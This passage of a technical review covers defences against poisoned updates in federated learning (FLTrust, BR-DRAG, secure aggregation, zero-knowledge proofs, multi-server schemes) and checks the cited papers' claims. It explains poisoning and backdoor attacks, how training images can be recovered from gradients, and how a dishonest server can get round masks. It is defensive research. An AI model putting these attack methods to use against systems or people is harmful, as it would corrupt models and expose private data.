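The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Updates that point away from the server's own therefore score zero. Next, the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that a client gains nothing by sending a very long one. Finally, it takes the mean of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

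$$\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}.$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is $(1, 0)$. Two honest clients and one attacker send the following.

| Sender | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Honest client 2 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
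| Attacker | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Dividing the weighted sum, $(1.5, 0.5)$, by the total of the scores, 1.71, gives about $(0.88, 0.29)$. The plain mean would be $(-2.33, 0.33)$, which moves the model backwards. Adding a hundred copies of this attacker would not change the result, because each would score zero.

The attacker does better by sending an update that partly aligns with $g_0$. If it sends $(1, -1)$, it gets a score of 0.71 and the result becomes $(0.83, 0)$, which cancels the second client's contribution to the second parameter. But every update with a positive weight has a positive cosine with $g_0$, so their weighted mean does too. If $g_0$ itself points the right way, an attacker can therefore push the model sideways but cannot reverse its direction.

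*FLTrust* also tested the rule with parts removed, on MNIST images split unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. With the full rule, the model misclassified at most 6% of test images under any attack. Without the clipping at zero, the error was 28% even when nobody attacked, and at least 90% under every attack. Without the rescaling, the rule withstood most attacks, but an attacker that multiplied a backdoored update by 100 raised the error to 94%. The root dataset can't replace the clients' data, since training on the server's 100 images alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% when the clients took part.

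One variant included the server's own update in the mean with a trust score of 1. An attack designed for this defence raised the variant's error to 94%, which is puzzling because an extra trusted update should dilute the malicious ones. The paper attributes the variant's weaker results to the small size of the root dataset, but that does not explain an error this high.

### How well it worked

In the main experiments, the root dataset had 100 examples and 20% of clients were malicious. The attackers knew every client's data and updates. The next table compares error rates on six tasks, including recognising activities from phone sensor data for 30 real users and classifying tissue images from cancer patients. "Worst attack" means the most damaging of four untargeted attacks.

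| Task | Mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | 4% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| MNIST, different clients | 4% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| FashionMNIST | 10% | 34% | 11% | 14% |
| CIFAR10 | 16% | 72% | 18% | 20% |
| Phone activity | 3% | 36% | 4% | 5% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 55% | 10% | 13% |

These are very good results, especially since trimmed mean was given the exact number of attackers. The method also limited a backdoor attack to at most 3% of the chosen inputs. On CIFAR10, the same attack succeeded 96% of the time against both the median and trimmed mean.

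One of the four untargeted attacks was adaptive. The attacker knows $g_0$ and searches for false updates that push the result as far as possible against the honest direction. The search starts from the 2019 Fang attack on trimmed mean, then improves each false update by trying random changes and adjusting it according to how much each one helps. On all six tasks, the adaptive attack produced the same error, to the nearest percentage point, as the attack it started from. The defence may be hard to beat, but the search was also weak. Each malicious client tried only 100 random directions per round, and the network used for MNIST has well over 100,000 parameters. *FLTrust* acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

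The paper is less clear about how many attackers the method tolerates. In one passage, it puts the limit at 90% of clients on the uneven MNIST split, for both older and adaptive attacks. A later passage gives "over 40%" for the adaptive attack on the same task, and between 40% and 60% or somewhat more across all six tasks. The lower figures are safer to rely on, and are still far above what Krum or trimmed mean withstood in the same tests.

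Other researchers' results were less favourable, but still positive. In *XFED*'s experiments, the method lost up to 12 percentage points of accuracy with 20% malicious clients, depending on the dataset and attack. *XFED* still found it the most consistent defence, even with 30% malicious clients, and recommends it wherever an operator can collect a small trusted dataset. Where that isn't possible, it recommends Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

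### A theorem that promises too much

*FLTrust* also offers a theorem that allows any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that clients take one local step per round, and that the root dataset follows the same distribution as the clients' data. If $w^*$ is the best possible model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\rho}, \qquad \Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}} .$$

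Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma_1$ measures how noisy the gradient is at the best model. The first term should shrink each round, leaving the second as the final error.

That final error is very large for a neural network. With 100 root examples and a million parameters, $\Delta_1$ is about $189\,\sigma_1$. The server would need about 3.6 million root examples to reduce it to $\sigma_1$. Even for the simplest model in the experiments, a logistic regression with about 3,400 parameters, $\Delta_1$ is $11\,\sigma_1$. The theorem therefore does little to explain why 100 examples were enough in practice.

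The first term has a more basic problem. The paper defines

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\,\alpha\,\Delta_2 + 2\,\alpha L\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss and $\Delta_2$ is another positive noise term. The proof sets $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which turns the last term into $\mu/L$. If $\mu/L$ is 0.5, for example, the square root is 0.97 and the bracket is at least 1.47. Then $\rho$ is negative, and the first term grows by at least 47% per round instead of shrinking. The bracket exceeds 1 for every possible value of $\mu/L$, so the theorem's condition for convergence, $|1-\rho| < 1$, can never hold. A different learning rate does not help.

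One step in the proof lets the combined update differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, which is enough to point it backwards. Even a tighter proof could not establish the claim for every number of attackers. If every client is malicious and sends an update almost at right angles to $g_0$, each score is tiny, but the server divides by the sum of the scores, so the model takes a full-length step sideways in every round and drifts away from the minimum. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

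### Other ways to use the server's data

A server can also test what an update does to the model's predictions, instead of comparing directions. Zeno, from 2019, scores each update by how much it would lower the loss on the server's own examples, with a penalty for length. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, adapt a cheaper score from its successor, Zeno++:

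$$s_i = -\langle g_i, \nabla f_0(w)\rangle - \beta\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_0$ is the loss on the server's data and $\beta$ sets the penalty. The first part estimates the drop in loss without running the updated model. In the earlier example, take $\nabla f_0 = (-1, 0)$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The honest clients then score 1.6 and 0.8, and the attacker scores −20. A client that sent $(20, 0)$ would also score −20, because the penalty outweighs the correct direction.

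Sageflow runs each client's model on the server's data and measures the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With ten classes, entropy ranges from zero for a fully confident prediction to 2.3 for a uniform guess. A model with high average entropy has probably been tampered with directly, so the server discards it. A model trained on swapped labels may be confidently wrong, which entropy does not reveal, so the server also weights each remaining model by the inverse of its loss, raised to an adjustable power. At a power of one, a model with a loss of 0.5 gets four times the weight of a model with a loss of 2 if both clients have the same amount of data.

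SmartFL lets the server learn the weights. It looks for non-negative weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to one and minimise the loss of the combined model on the server's data:

$$\min_{p}\ f_0\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,w^i\right).$$

With 20 clients, the server fits only 20 numbers, even if the model has millions of parameters, so around a hundred examples can be enough. The server can also find a useful combination of models that look poor individually.

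Both methods can miss backdoors. Clean server data contains no triggers, so a backdoored model that behaves normally without the trigger will show normal loss and entropy.

### Where the data would come from

The obvious objection is that a clean, representative dataset may not exist. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that privacy rules make one hard to build. *FLTrust* argues that 100 examples are cheap to collect. Google had employees type on Gboard, and a company could pay people to label a few digits. This addresses the cost, but Google's employees may not type like the public, and labelling will not produce scans of a rare disease that the operator has never seen.

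The experiments largely avoid this difficulty. *FLTrust* drew its default root dataset at random from the clients' clean training data and then removed those examples from the clients, so the root dataset matched the clients' data by design. A real server could not sample clients' data this way. *FLTrust* also notes that the method may fail if an attacker poisons the root dataset, for instance through an insider or data gathered from the internet.

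*FLTrust* tested root datasets that contain too much of one class. On CIFAR10, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 80% with a balanced root dataset. It fell to 73% when one class supplied 40% of the examples, to 32% when it supplied 60%, and to 10%, equivalent to random guessing, when it supplied 80%. In that last case, the model failed even without an attacker. Such a dataset mostly teaches the server's model to predict the common class, so $g_0$ points in a poor direction and honest clients whose updates point elsewhere lose their weight.

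*XFED* repeated this test in 2026 on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the attack's damage.

| Share of root data from one class | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 30% | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
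| 50% | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 70% | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

Bias in the trusted dataset lowers accuracy without an attack and nearly doubles the damage from one. Accuracy declines more gradually than on CIFAR10, and the method still works surprisingly well in the last row of the table, where only ten examples are left for the other 99 classes. But the attackers in these tests did not know which defence they faced. *XFED* also treats 10% as the unbiased case, which is correct for ten classes, but an even share for 100 classes would be 1%, so even its best figures include some bias.

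### Synthetic and borrowed data

Mai and colleagues tested whether the server could use data that clearly differs from the clients'. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, they gave the server 900 images of characters in a cursive computer font, at various sizes and angles. For CIFAR10, they gave it 900 pictures from another collection that lacks frogs, one of CIFAR10's ten classes. Training on these images alone gave at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

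Their server uses the data both to filter clients and to train the model. In each round, it samples 20 clients and drops the half with the lowest loss-based scores. It combines the remaining updates with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and limits the length of the resulting step. It then trains the combined model on its own data for a few steps. If 12 of the 20 clients are malicious and the filter drops ten of them, eight honest and two malicious clients remain, which restores an honest majority.

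The next table shows accuracy with 60% malicious clients and very different client datasets. Without attackers, the geometric median alone reached 85% on EMNIST and 71% on CIFAR10.

| Method | EMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median alone | 5% | 12% |
| With the filter | 2% | 12% |
| With server training | 8% | 13% |
| With both | 77% | 45% |

Neither addition works alone, but together they recover most of the accuracy on EMNIST and some of it on CIFAR10. Mai and colleagues describe the server as an honest learner that guides the filter and helps the model converge. With 30% malicious clients, the benefit was only a few points because the geometric median already performed fairly well.

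The result is encouraging, but the attacks were simple. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates, the other half trained on shifted labels, and none tried to evade the filter. An attacker who knew what the server's data lacked could target that gap, for instance by damaging only the recognition of frogs. The method also has no convergence proof, and its accuracy depends more on its settings than the paper suggests. On a milder EMNIST split with 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 21% with the lowest weight for the server's training that the paper considers effective, and 75% with the next one up.

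They also tried a filter that drops every update with a negative cosine, as FLTrust does. With one setting, accuracy on the milder EMNIST split fell from 85% to 61% even with no attackers. The server's training had moved the model to a point where the filter rejected the clients' updates, so learning stopped. This should be less likely with FLTrust, which never trains the shared model directly on its root data, but the result shows that unrepresentative data can make a filter reject honest clients' updates.

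### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object to FLTrust's habit of dropping opposed updates, since an honest client with unusual data may send one. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every update but pulls it towards the server's:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i + \lambda_i\,g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-\cos\theta_i),$$

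where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$ and $c$ sets the strength of the pull. The server then takes the plain mean of the corrected updates. With $c = 0.5$, the value in their experiments, the two honest updates from the earlier example become $(1, 0)$ and $(0.75, 0.60)$. The attacker's $(-10, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, which is simply the server's own update. The mean is $(0.92, 0.20)$.

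At this setting, every corrected update moves the model at least half the length of $g_0$ in the server's direction, whatever the client sent. This limits attackers more than FLTrust does, because they can no longer stall the model by sending updates at right angles to $g_0$. But BR-DRAG also depends more on the root dataset. If $g_0$ is wrong, BR-DRAG pulls honest clients' updates in the wrong direction too.

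Xiao and colleagues report that BR-DRAG beat FLTrust by about 10 and 13 percentage points on CIFAR10 at two levels of heterogeneity, with 30% of clients sending reversed updates. It also kept converging with 60% malicious clients. But they used 3,000 root examples, thirty times FLTrust's default, and their comparison may be unfair. The formula they print for FLTrust keeps the length of each client's update and replaces its direction with the server's, whereas FLTrust actually keeps the direction and replaces the length. In a second comparison, they put FLTrust's trust scores into their own method but divided by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores. In the example above, this shrinks FLTrust's step from $(0.88, 0.29)$ to $(0.50, 0.17)$, which would slow its training.

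They also deliberately damaged the root dataset. BR-DRAG with 5% corrupted root examples did about as well as FLTrust with clean ones, and BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust after losing three classes from its root data. The same doubt about the baseline applies here. The severity of the second test is also unclear, because the text gives the dataset as CIFAR-100, where three classes are 3% of the total, but the figure's caption gives it as CIFAR-10, where they are 30%.

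The paper's convergence theorem allows any share of attackers, but its value of $c$ depends on that share and on the average cosine between the attackers' updates and $g_0$, and the server knows neither. The theorem's simpler form covers only attackers whose updates point away from $g_0$ on average, and these are the easiest to catch.

### Handing the check to an outside auditor

If the operator has no suitable data, another organisation might have some. In FL-OA, the server forwards every client's update to an outside auditor that holds a root dataset. The auditor trains on that dataset, compares each client's update with its own, and returns a score and a processed update for each client. The server then takes the weighted mean.

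This approach mostly replaces strong assumptions with others, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid them. Someone must still own clean data that suits the task, and the auditor must be honest, which they justify by pointing to legal rules and the company's reputation. They accept that the auditor's data will differ from the clients', and try to compensate by making honest updates more alike. Each client computes two gradients per training step instead of one and adds a correction towards the shared model. This roughly doubles the computation on the device, whereas FLTrust leaves clients' training unchanged. The auditor also examines only the parameters it judges most important, because distances become less informative as the number of parameters grows.

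A regulator or a university might fill this role for a group of hospitals. But this would give a second organisation access to every individual update, so clients who worry about what the server could learn from their updates would have the same worry about that organisation.

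## The case for hiding individual updates from the server

A server or auditor that reads every update can sometimes work out the data behind an update. A server that sees only the sum of the updates learns much less, but it also cannot use the defences described so far.

### How an update reveals its training data

Consider one unit in the first layer of a neural network, connected to every pixel of an image $x$. It computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are parameters. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

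$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta .$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the image. Suppose the pixels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The server receives 0.02, 0.09 and 0.05 for the weights and 0.1 for $b$, and dividing by 0.1 returns the three pixels exactly. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) warns that attackers can recover "pixel-perfect" training data from updates. That is literally true here, where the client takes one training step on one image and the first layer is fully connected.

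Larger batches make this harder. Suppose the client adds a second image with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.3. The division now gives 0.65, 0.30 and 0.50, a blend of the two images. But many networks use units that switch off for some inputs, which makes $\delta$ zero for those inputs. If a unit is active for only one image in the batch, the server can still recover that image exactly from the unit's gradient.

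When division does not work, the server can search instead. In gradient inversion, it looks for made-up inputs $x'$ and labels $y'$ that would have produced the gradient $g$ it received:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \ \lVert \nabla \ell(w_t; x', y') - g \rVert^2 .$$

To reconstruct a client's images, the server can start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step, as ordinary training adjusts parameters, until they produce a gradient close to the one the client sent. The search becomes harder with larger batches, because more images contribute to the same gradient, and with federated averaging, because the server sees only the total effect of many local steps. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) consider the risk greatest when there are few clients or the updates are sparse.

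This suggests defending clients by showing the server only the sum of their gradients. If 100 clients each send one gradient, the server then faces the same problem as with a single batch a hundred times larger.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation gives the server that sum without the individual updates. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds a self-mask that it doesn't share in full with anyone.

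Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 3. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 65, and B and C share 22. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 141 becomes 41 and −10 becomes 90.

| Client | Update | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40, +65 | 31 | 41 |
| B | 7 | −40, +22 | 58 | 47 |
| C | 3 | −65, −22 | 74 | 90 |

The three messages add up to 178, which wraps to 78. The pairwise masks cancel in this sum, but the self-masks remain. They add up to 163, which wraps to 63, and subtracting 63 from 78 leaves 15, the correct total.

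Phones often drop out halfway through a round, so each client splits its self-mask and private key into shares in advance and gives them to other clients, who can reconstruct either secret if enough of them cooperate. If C drops out, the others reveal their shares of C's key, which the server uses to work out the masks 65 and 22. It then removes those masks and the self-masks of A and B from A's and B's messages, which leaves 12.

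If C sent its message, the others reveal its self-mask instead. They must never reveal both secrets, because with the self-mask and the two pairwise masks the server could turn C's message of 90 back into 3. The self-mask also protects a client that is merely slow, because its message may arrive after the server has learned the client's pairwise masks.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of clients. A thousand clients form 499,500 pairs, so later protocols let each client exchange masks with only a few neighbours. With 40 neighbours each, there are only 20,000 pairs.

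### What the server can no longer compute

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates cannot calculate their median. For example, 5, 7 and 3 have the same sum as 0, 0 and 15, but the medians are 5 and 0. The sum is not enough for Krum or FLDetector either. A server with a root dataset can still compare the sum with its own update, but it cannot give each client a trust score. It could discard a suspicious sum, but then one attacker could cause every round it joins to be discarded.

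Masking does not make the mean more robust either. In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) ran tests on CIFAR10 with 20% malicious clients and similar data at every client. Accuracy was 52.6% with plain federated averaging and 53.4% with secure aggregation.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

The server can still limit the size of each hidden update with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The client first sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and then proves that the update's length is at most some bound $B$.

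One way to do this relies on a theorem from number theory: every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. If the update $x$ consists of whole numbers and is no longer than $B$, the client can find $a_1, \dots, a_4$ such that

$$B^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 .$$

If $B = 5$ and $x = (3, 1)$, the squared length is 10, which is 15 less than $B^2 = 25$, and $15 = 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$. The client proves, without revealing the numbers, that the squared length and these four squares add up to 25. An update of $(6, 1)$ has a squared length of 37, and adding squares cannot reduce that to 25. Because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around, the client must also prove that none of its numbers is large enough to make the sum wrap around.

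*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system built around such proofs. Each client encrypts its update with a key of only 256 numbers and splits the key among a committee of 512 other clients. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server. The server can then reconstruct the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates but no individual update.

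A malicious client could send committee members shares that do not match, so that they add up different things and get a meaningless result. A member who receives a bad share therefore sends the server a complaint with a proof, and the server excludes the malicious client before the final addition. In some earlier systems, such as RoFL, the server has to abandon the round when it detects cheating. Here it can finish the round, and it learns the sum and which clients broke the rules.

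### How far size-limited attackers can move the mean

Suppose $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious, all clients have equal weight, and no update is longer than $B$. If $h$ is the mean of the honest updates and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the malicious ones, the server computes

$$\Big(1 - \frac{m}{n}\Big)h + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j .$$

The second term has length at most $mB/n$. With $B = 1$, ten attackers among 100 clients can contribute at most 0.1 per round.

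Whether 0.1 matters depends on how much the honest clients agree. If all 90 send the same update of length 1, their part of the overall mean has length 0.9, and the attackers can reduce it only to 0.8. If the 90 updates are instead all at right angles to one another, their own mean has length $1/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.105$, and their part of the overall mean has length 0.095. Ten attackers who together contribute 0.1 in the opposite direction then reverse the model's update.

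In this unfavourable case, the attackers outweigh the honest clients once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n-m}$, so 32 attackers are enough among 1,000 clients. They can also push in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, ten attackers among 100 clients could move the model by a total of 10, which is ten times the maximum length the server accepts for an update.

A size limit works best against attacks that depend on one very large update. Ma and colleagues cite a study of backdoors in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest update sizes stopped almost all attacks that scale up an update. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks evade such limits. *A Little Is Enough*, which makes small changes to many parameters, is a likely example.

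### The cost of the proofs

Ma and colleagues measured their system on an Apple M4 processor and simulated the network. For an update of roughly 1,000 parameters, a client needed about 1.1 seconds of computation and sent 166 KB. For one of 16,000 parameters, it needed 15 seconds and sent 660 KB.

Armadillo's main improvement is that it reduces waiting time. It needs three rounds of messages to compute one sum, while the closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13, and the server must wait for slow clients in each round. With 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds to compute a sum, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust.

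However, the largest model tested is about 100 times smaller than the network of 1,663,370 parameters mentioned earlier. If computation and communication grow in proportion to model size, each client would need about 25 minutes of computation per training round for that network and would send more than 50 MB. Ma and colleagues say that their design is for small models on phones and similar devices. Their settings also require each parameter of an update to be a whole number between −6 and 6. They measured computation and communication but not the accuracy of trained models, so it is unclear how such coarse rounding affects learning.

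### Running FLTrust across two servers

With a second server, an operator can use more than a size limit. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, run FLTrust without showing either server an update. The client adds a random mask $r$ to its update $g$ and sends $g + r$ to the first server. The second server knows $r$ and holds the root dataset. To weight the client, the servers need the length of $g$ and its cosine with the root update $g_0$. They get the length from

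$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert g+r\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,(g+r)\cdot r .$$

If $g = (3, 4)$ and $r = (10, -2)$, the first server holds $(13, 2)$. The three terms are 173, 104 and 252, and $173 + 104 - 252 = 25$, so the length of $g$ is 5. If $g_0 = (1, 0)$, the first server computes $(13, 2) \cdot g_0 = 13$ and the second computes $r \cdot g_0 = 10$. The difference is 3, and dividing it by the length gives a cosine of 0.6.

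The slow part is computing $(g+r) \cdot r$, because each server knows only one of the two vectors. The first server computes it on an encrypted copy of $r$, with one operation per parameter. Qin and colleagues therefore first multiply both vectors by a random matrix, which leaves them with fewer entries but approximately the same lengths. By their formula, keeping a squared length within 10% of its true value with 99% probability takes about 1,320 entries, however many parameters the model has.

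They report that this cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17, compared with their own uncompressed version. The defence still worked when they shrank updates by a factor of 10,000. For a model with a million parameters, this leaves 100 numbers, and the same formula allows an error of about 36%. FLTrust apparently tolerates rough estimates of length. The servers apply the final weights to the full masked updates, so the compression does not make the new model itself less precise.

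The second server learns each client's length and cosine. These reveal little if the server follows the protocol, but a dishonest server could choose $g_0$ to learn more. In the example, $g_0 = (1, 0)$ let it work out that the client's first parameter was 3. If the two servers collude, they can subtract $r$ from $g + r$ and recover every update. Like FLTrust, the defence also needs a representative root dataset. Qin and colleagues report that it withstood up to 40% malicious clients.

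### Krum and trimmed mean on encrypted updates

Kasyap and colleagues support more rules, including Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust. Two or more servers each hold part of a decryption key, so one honest server can stop the others from decrypting an update. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers decrypt intermediate results that they have multiplied by a secret random factor $\rho$. For Krum, they decrypt $\rho^2(u_i - u_j)^2$ for each parameter of each pair of clients. The factor is the same for every client in a round, so it doesn't change which updates are closest.

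The table shows how much data this required with two servers and 100,000 parameters, in gigabytes.

| Clients | Size limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Krum compares every pair of clients, so doubling the number of clients should require about four times as much data. The figures follow this pattern from 50 to 100 clients but only double from 100 to 200. The figure for 200 clients may therefore be too low, and about 52 GB would fit the pattern. FLTrust needs much less data because it compares each client's update only with the server's own.

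The random factor $\rho$ hides less than Kasyap and colleagues claim. With FLTrust, the servers see each parameter of the client's update multiplied by $\rho$ and by the matching parameter of their own update. They know their own update, so they can divide by it to get $\rho u_i$, which is the client's entire update except for its scale. The division that recovered an image from one unit works equally well on $\rho u_i$, because $\rho$ appears in both gradients and cancels.

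Kasyap and colleagues offer a proof that the decrypted values look uniformly random. That may hold for one value, but several values scaled by the same factor keep their ratios. They acknowledge this when discussing limitations, saying that the method suits rules that rely on order, sign or "magnitude ratios". They also add a random number to each result so that a server and a client working together cannot calculate $\rho$. But this number must be too small to change the order of the results, so it cannot hide approximate ratios.

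Another leak could be worse, because each client publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$, where $g$ is now a public number, to let the servers check one another's work. Anyone can recover $u$ from $g^u$ by trying every possible value, unless there are too many to try. If the client rounds its parameters to 16 bits, there are only 65,536. Armadillo's commitments prevent this by including a fresh random number each time. PRoVeFL would need a similar change before its privacy guarantee could hold.

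Encryption also does not make the rules more robust. Kasyap and colleagues report only a minimal loss of accuracy on CIFAR10 with 40% malicious clients, even under the 2019 Fang attack. In *XFED*'s tests, the same attack lowered trimmed mean's accuracy by 52 points with only 20% malicious clients. The difference must therefore come from the test conditions.

Ma and colleagues object more generally to using several servers, because a company that runs all of them can hardly guarantee that they will not collude, and outside servers add engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently used a single server. The objection is weaker for a group of hospitals, which could ask two independent institutions to run the servers.

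### Sums over small groups

A single server can regain some ability to compare updates by running secure aggregation separately in small groups of clients. Nath and Kasyap divide clients at random into groups of four or five in each round. The server learns each group's sum and applies Krum, the median or another robust rule to the sums. They simulate quantum hardware to hide the individual updates, but the grouping would also work with ordinary masks.

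Smaller groups are less likely to contain an attacker, but they give less privacy. The next table shows the expected share of groups with no attacker when the server divides 100 clients at random.

| Clients per group | 5 attackers | 10 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 77% | 58% | 32% |
| 10 | 58% | 33% | 10% |

With groups of five, 20 attackers contaminate about two thirds of the sums, which leaves no honest majority for a rule that relies on one. Averaging within a group does not help much, because an attacker can compensate by sending an update five times larger. A size limit on individual updates would prevent this, so it could work well with grouping. Rejecting a contaminated group also discards the updates of its honest members.

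### Overlapping groups in DSFL

Herath and colleagues combine groups with two servers. They start from an earlier system, LSFL, in which each client sends $w + \varepsilon$ to one server and $w - \varepsilon$ to the other, where $w$ is its model and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. To help find outliers, the second server halves each share it holds, subtracts the mean model and sends the result to the first server.

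They show that one dishonest client can break this. Suppose the mean is 5, and the second server holds shares of 12 from client 1 and 20 from client 2. It sends the values 1 and 5 to the first server. If client 1 tells the first server that its share was 12, the first server can compute client 2's share as $12 + 2 \times (5 - 1) = 20$. It then has both of client 2's shares and can average them to get client 2's model. The same calculation works for every other client.

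In DSFL, the second server receives sums over overlapping groups instead. With ten clients, it gets one sum covering all ten and six covering three clients each. It measures how far each group's mean lies from the overall mean and adds up these distances for each client. The first server keeps the eight clients whose totals are closest to the median.

Herath and colleagues argue that seven sums cannot determine ten unknown models. This is true in general, but it does not protect every client against collusion. In their example, one group contains clients 1, 6 and 8 and another contains clients 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting one sum from the other gives client 8's model minus client 9's. If client 9 colludes with the server, the server can recover client 8's model, which is the kind of attack that DSFL was meant to prevent. The scoring is also flawed, because client 1 belongs to three of the small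 groups and client 4 to only one, so client 1 will tend to have a higher total even if both are honest.

DSFL's reported accuracy is high but hard to interpret. With 20% malicious clients, it reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data, and 61.2% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, when their data differed. The abstract contrasts these results with 9.39% for federated averaging, but that figure comes from a CIFAR-100 test with dissimilar data and 10% malicious clients. Another table reports 28.1% for federated averaging on the same task despite twice as many attackers, so one of the tables may have its columns swapped.

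DSFL needs little time and data, at 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB per round with ten clients. Plain federated averaging took 22.4 milliseconds and 512 KB, and a method based on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, took about a second and 13.2 MB. But 512 KB holds only about 131,000 parameters at the usual four bytes each. The smallest network in the accuracy tests has more than a million, so DSFL would need more time and data for those networks.

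### What the sum still reveals

Even a perfectly protected sum contains information about the clients. If a language model's gradient shows which words a client typed, the sum shows which words somebody in the group typed. Kasyap and colleagues also cite attacks that infer the classes or labels of clients' data from aggregated gradients. This information is about the group, and may be harmless when the group contains thousands of people, but it could be sensitive when the group is three hospitals.

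Sums from several rounds can reveal more about one client. In the earlier example, the updates from A, B and C had a total of 15. If C misses the next round and the other updates barely change, the total falls to 12, and the server can infer that C's update was about 3. Real updates change between rounds, but honest ones are fairly predictable, and FLDetector works only because of this. Ma and colleagues report that So and colleagues showed that a server can infer client data from sums over many rounds unless it chooses the participants carefully. Their remedy is to partition the clients, which limits how the server can combine them from round to round. This risk restricts Nath and Kasyap's approach, because drawing new random groups every round gives the server many different combinations to compare.

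### How a dishonest server gets around the masks

A server that breaks the protocol can obtain individual updates despite secure aggregation. İşler and colleagues describe an attack in which the server tells some clients that others have dropped out when they have not. Clients may then reveal secrets they should have kept, such as both the key and the self-mask of the same client. One proposed remedy requires the server to announce on a public ledger who is online, but this lets everyone see who took part.

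A server can also send different models to different clients. If it designs most of them so that the resulting updates are close to zero or easy to predict, the sum mainly reflects the one client it is targeting. The masks still work as intended, but they no longer hide that client's update. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the committee would exclude any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's. Armadillo's committee members also refuse to continue if too few clients are included, so the server cannot obtain a sum containing only one client's update.

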